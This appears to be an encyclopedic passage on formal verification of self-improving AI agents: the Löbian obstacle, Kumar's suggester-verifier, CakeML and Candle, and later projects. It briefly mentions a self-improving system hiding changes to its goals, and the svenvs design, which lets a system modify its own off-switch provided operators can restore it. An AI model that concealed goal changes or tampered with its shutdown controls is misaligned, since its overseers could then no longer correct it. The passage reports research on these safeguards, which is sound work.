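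Besides finishing the robot, they suggested improving model polymorphism and designing agents that could also use reasoning other than proof. They thought it was too early for proofs about AI in general, because it was still unclear what one should prove. For highly reliable systems, they suggested looking for designs that reduce a hard question about safety to whether a program meets its specification. They compared this to seL4, an operating system kernel for which an argument about the system's architecture makes it feasible to verify security. The suggester-verifier applies the same idea to an agent, because the agent's safety depends on a small checker and not on the intelligence that proposes its actions.

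### Self-reference in type theory

While Kumar worked in HOL, MIRI was also studying self-reference in type theory, the kind of logic behind theorem provers such as Coq and Agda. From April 1 to 3, 2016, it hosted the workshop "Self-Reference, Type Theory, and Formal Verification" to study systems that contain a model of themselves, using both type theory and automated theorem provers. FLI's page for the grant, Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), lists the workshop among the project's activities, along with a longer series of talks and workshops on robust and beneficial AI that summer.

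A few weeks earlier, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein had completed a draft with machine-checked proofs of Löb's theorem. They submitted it to ICFP 2016, a functional programming conference, according to Gross's *Drafts*. The proofs in *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) are written in Agda, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. In type theory, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type, which must always finish running. If □X is the type of syntax trees for programs of type X, then a proof of □X → X is an interpreter, a program that takes a syntax tree and returns the value it describes.

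If every program in a language terminates and Löb's theorem holds for the language, then having an interpreter for its own programs at every type would make the language inconsistent. It would have an interpreter for the empty type, which corresponds to a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it would then also have a program of that type. CakeML programs can run forever, so this argument does not rule out an `eval` operation in CakeML. Kumar's difficulty with `eval` came instead from unfinished research on semantics and compilation.

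The shortest version in the draft takes 12 lines. It adds Löb's theorem as a rule to a tiny language, then interprets that language in Agda to show that the rule is consistent. A longer version, of about a hundred lines, derives the theorem from a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. The quine takes the place of the self-referential sentence ψ in the usual proof. A further version builds the quine from an operation that adds one level of quotation to a syntax tree. This version assumes the operation, and the draft leaves constructing it within type theory to future work.

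Kumar's grant probably did not pay for the Agda proof. Gross writes in *lob* that he began the quine-based version with Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015, the month before FLI announced its awards. FLI's page for Kumar's project does not list the proof or any other publication. MIRI also had separate money from FLI, and counted a research grant of $83,309 in its 2016 income.

Gallagher was an intern at MIRI, which had planned to hire one or two type theorists to develop tools full-time. In its review of 2016, MIRI postponed the hiring for at least another six months and noted that Gallagher had continued to make useful contributions. It did not mention Kumar's agent. MIRI had intended to give Vingean reflection a lower priority that year because it had seen no major advance since Fallenstein proposed model polymorphism in late 2012. It then reported more progress than expected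 and attributed this to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

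## Disputed relevance and later work, 2016 to 2026

Advisers to Open Philanthropy criticized Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper on the grounds that agents that weigh evidence may never face the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's work on logical induction was relevant to this criticism. To judge MIRI's research in 2016, Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics assess five recent papers and results. Two of the four advisers reviewed the HOL paper, and Open Philanthropy published their reviews without names.

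### The internal reviews and Soares's replies

One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, and the other called it a meaningful step forward, but both doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter for practical AI. In the reviews that Open Philanthropy released, one adviser rated the work's promise "fairly typical" of AI safety research, and the other rated the work "less promising than usual". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered them point by point in September 2016.

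The less favourable reviewer expected AI systems to reason heuristically and use logic where it helps, but not to work mainly by proving theorems. Soares agreed that real agents will rely on heuristics. He replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. This reply is strongest for a system whose designers can say what ideal its heuristics approximate. A system trained on data may reason well without approximating any method anyone has written down.

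The other reviewer thought the obstacle probably disappears for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. Soares also agreed with this, noting that people more or less manage to trust themselves, but he wanted a theory of how such trust works and saw logical induction as a step towards one. He thought his real disagreement with the advisers was on two other points. He thought aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than they expected, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI comes first.

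The reviewer who expected heuristic AI also saw easier ways around the obstacle for agents that do rely on proofs. Designers could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors, or divide the agent into modules and let it improve some of them as long as they kept certain weak properties. Soares wrote that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help. Adding axioms for a finite number of successors does help, but he considered it a treatment for a symptom. MIRI was studying the failure because its best models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, not because it wanted to run an arithmetical agent and would not accept a large finite limit on successors.

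Soares also replied to the external reviewer that building practical AI out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He wrote that the goal was to encourage the program verification community to develop tools for safety-critical systems that adapt. By that standard, the project's value depends more on whether the tools improved and anyone used them than on whether future AI resembles a theorem prover.

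The more favourable adviser thought work like Kumar's would be very relevant in a future where people prove that an AI system will never do anything obviously dumb, while still leaving it a wide choice of actions. But the advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

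### Christiano's objection

The more favourable reviewer referred to Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, which is also on Arbital. Christiano considers an agent A that shares our values, estimates every quantity as well as we do, and is thinking about building another agent, B. A can estimate how good the outcome will be if B exists, just as it estimates other quantities. If B has the same values, A should realise that B's existence will tend to be good, without needing to prove that everything B believes is true.

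On this view, an agent should treat its own judgements much like a wise colleague's, as evidence that further evidence can override. Christiano applies this to the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that discovers it has assigned X a probability of 49% can then start believing X. Under the reflection principle □φ → φ, by contrast, nothing can override a proof.

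One reply is that small risks add up, so a long series of self-improvements needs near certainty at each step. Christiano thinks the series would be short. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it could redo most of the earlier design work. The old version can also monitor the new one as it operates. Christiano worries most about errors that change a system's goals and lead it to hide the change, but he expects these to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

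The argument assumes an agent that already has our values and sound judgement. Soares doubted that people could build such an agent without understanding how it reasons. If they can, the agent needs no separate theory for approving its successors. Christiano accepts that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, but he thinks answering this will take different techniques from the ones MIRI was using.

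### The missing parts of the agent

Kumar and his colleagues later built much of what the Botworld agent had lacked, mainly for CakeML and its theorem prover, Candle. Abrahamsson (2020), in *A verified proof checker for higher-order logic*, presented a program that reads a finished proof and provably accepts only valid ones. The checker is written as functions in HOL, and a tool generated CakeML code from them. The external reviewer had found this kind of checker missing.

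*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022), which Kumar co-authored, describes a verified copy of HOL Light and proves its soundness down to the machine code. Every statement that the running program exports as a theorem is therefore valid in higher-order logic. But an agent would still need a reflection principle to rely on its successor's proofs.

The finished Candle depended on a program being able to run code that it receives as data, the operation that had been missing in 2017. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023), which Kumar again co-authored, added this operation to CakeML as `Eval`. `Eval` takes new CakeML code while a program is running, compiles it, puts the machine code in memory after the existing code, and jumps to it. Old and new code can then call each other.

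Running the compiler inside a program was the easier part. The compiler passes each program through eight intermediate languages, and its correctness proof has to say what the program means in each. A fresh block of machine code has no obvious meaning in any of them. Sewell and colleagues solved this with an oracle, an imaginary list of all the programs that `Eval` will receive during a run:

1. When the new machine code is about to run, the semantics takes the next program from the list.
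2. It compiles that program and checks that the result matches the machine code byte for byte.
3. It then gives the machine code the meaning of that program.

The oracle exists only in the proof, so the running program does not need it.

In 2023, `Eval` worked only on Linux computers with x64 processors, and it never freed the memory that new code occupied. The proof does not cover the steps that make newly written memory executable. `Eval` was fast enough for ordinary use. Candle loaded its basic library in 98 seconds, using `Eval` 4,356 times, while HOL Light took about 75 seconds to load its own version.

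For Kumar's agent, `Eval` probably removes the need to splice each suggester into the verifier. Candle already runs arbitrary proof scripts from its users. They can combine theorems but cannot forge one, because only the kernel can create a value of type "theorem". A verifier could run a new suggester in the same way, but somebody would still have to prove that the verifier uses `Eval` safely. CakeML's type checker rejects programs that contain `Eval`, since it cannot examine code that has not arrived yet, so Sewell and colleagues had to write a separate safety proof for Candle's command loop.

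In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025) made some calculations inside HOL4 about ten times faster, using CakeML's compiler as a test. This might help with proofs that run a robot's program step by step. It is less likely to help much with the slow reflection library, where the time goes into replaying definitions and proving that the inner and outer versions agree. Neither `Eval` nor Candle provides the finished library for model polymorphism or a complete correctness proof for the suggester-verifier.

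### Successors that prove nothing new

How much of that library a self-improving system needs depends on what it wants to change. Suppose a theorem prover for a system T is considering a faster proof checker. It can ask for a proof of this statement:

For every φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then T proves φ.

The statement is a comparison of two ways of checking proofs, not a claim that φ is true, so T can often prove it without a reflection principle. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa works like this. It starts with a simple proof checker. Users can replace it with a checker that takes larger steps, and so accepts much shorter proofs, once they have proved that the new checker accepts only theorems the original could prove. Logicians call a larger system a conservative extension of T if it proves nothing new in T's own language.

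The statement above can be false for a successor with a stronger logic. For example, let T′ be T with the added axiom that T is consistent. T′ proves this axiom, but a consistent T does not. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T also cannot prove that T′ is sound, so accepting T′ requires an assumption from outside T, such as the large cardinals in LCA t.

A theorem prover needs only a proof that a new checker accepts nothing but theorems of T. An agent must also conclude that its successor's actions are safe, so it faces the Löbian obstacle even if the successor proves nothing new.

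Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, applies the idea of conservative extension to programming languages. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A user's program runs at the bottom, and the interpreter on each level is data that the level above can change. In older systems of this kind, a change could alter the meaning of any program, which made it very hard to prove anything about them. Amin requires every change to come with a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that the changed interpreter is a conservative extension, which here means that it can give meaning to new programs but must preserve the meaning of existing ones.

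In Amin's main example, the notation (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2. Normally (2 3 4) means nothing, because 2 is not a function. Amin changes the interpreter so that applying a number multiplies it by its arguments, which makes (2 3 4) evaluate to 24. The system allows this change because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses another change, which would double every numerical result, because that change has no valid proof.

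This is close to the suggester-verifier design. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a large language model, and only the checker needs to be trusted. A heuristic system can therefore supply the proofs, although one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had treated heuristic AI as a reason to expect little from this research. The rules for accepting a change can change with permission from the level above, while Lean's kernel stays the same. Amin also cites Kumar's dissertation for the techniques used to reason about changed interpreters, and lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

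A developer who uses the name emberian has gone further towards replacing the prover itself. According to emberian, the *svenvs* project contains HOL4 proofs that a system can modify Candle's inference rules and repeatedly optimise its kernel without losing soundness. These changes add no logical strength. Nobody has replaced the kernel live, though the project has let a running Candle program add rules to its own toolkit. The automatic checks that run whenever the code changes cover only the part written purely in HOL4, not the layers that involve the real Candle.

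For a successor with a stronger logic, svenvs relies on an assumption named `loeb_reflection`, which emberian describes as the one genuinely open assumption. The plan is to derive it from LCA using Fallenstein and Kumar's code, but the computation needs too much processor time and memory. This looks like the scaling problem Kumar and Fallenstein reported in 2017, though that is an inference. emberian calls it a hardware limit and "not a logic gap". That description is fair only if one accepts LCA, because the large cardinals would remain an assumption even if the computation finished.

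### One proof system for all time

Another way to avoid stronger logics is to keep the logic fixed. The blog post *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, apparently by the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala, proposes self-improving compilers as a test case for AI safety. A correct compiler turns source code into a program with the same behaviour, and a compiler is itself a program. If somebody proves the first compiler correct and uses it to compile its own source, the resulting compiler is also correct. By induction, so is every later compiler in the chain.

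The chain involves no reflection principle, because none of its compilers acts on a statement merely because something has proved it. The simplest version of the loop improves very little. If the source code stays the same and always gives the same output, the second round reproduces the program from the first. Further progress requires new source code or a search that gets better with more computing power. The post proposes such a search, using a compiler that explores many alternative programs in parallel.

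One can extend this approach to other systems by choosing a proof system T at the start and requiring a T-proof of safety for everything built later. Nobody then has to justify a new logic. Whether this avoids the Löbian obstacle depends on what the proof has to cover:

- **Only the new system's own behaviour.** The designers check each proof, or use a checker that never changes, and they need to trust T only once. This is like the operating system with a fixed updater that Fallenstein and Kumar described.
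- **Everything the new system may go on to build.** If it will accept any successor that has a T-proof of safety, the proof about it has to show, inside T, that those successors really will be safe. That takes the reflection principle for T, and the obstacle returns even though the logic has never changed.

A fixed proof system therefore works when people or a permanent checker approve each successor in turn, but it does not let an agent prove for itself that an open-ended chain of successors will be safe. Model polymorphism was designed for that problem.

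### Tests, cheap proofs and missing specifications

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require a proof. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not try to establish that a change is safe in every situation. This approach is closer to the empirical checking that Christiano expected to be enough, but its results provide little evidence about situations that the tests leave out.

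Proofs may also be getting much cheaper to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI will change the economics of formal verification, and that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It does no harm if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

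This could reduce the four person-years that Kumar estimated for the Botworld agent. Any estimate of the reduction would be a guess, because Kumar and Fallenstein did not break the figure down. AI would probably help most with finishing the correctness proof and writing a better reflection library.

Making proofs easier to produce also does not settle what to prove. The January 2017 slides list "Specifications Needed!" first under formal methods for AI. The compiler post uses a compiler as its test case partly because everyone agrees on what a correct compiler does, but it identifies gaps even in that specification. For example, a compiler that serves many customers could meet the usual specification and still leak one customer's confidential code to another, through its choice between equally correct outputs or the time it takes to respond.

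In svenvs, emberian tries to make the specification as small as possible. The system may change anything, including its own off-switch, as long as its operator can always bring it back to a state called "home". A person still has to define "home" correctly, because the proofs take that definition as given.
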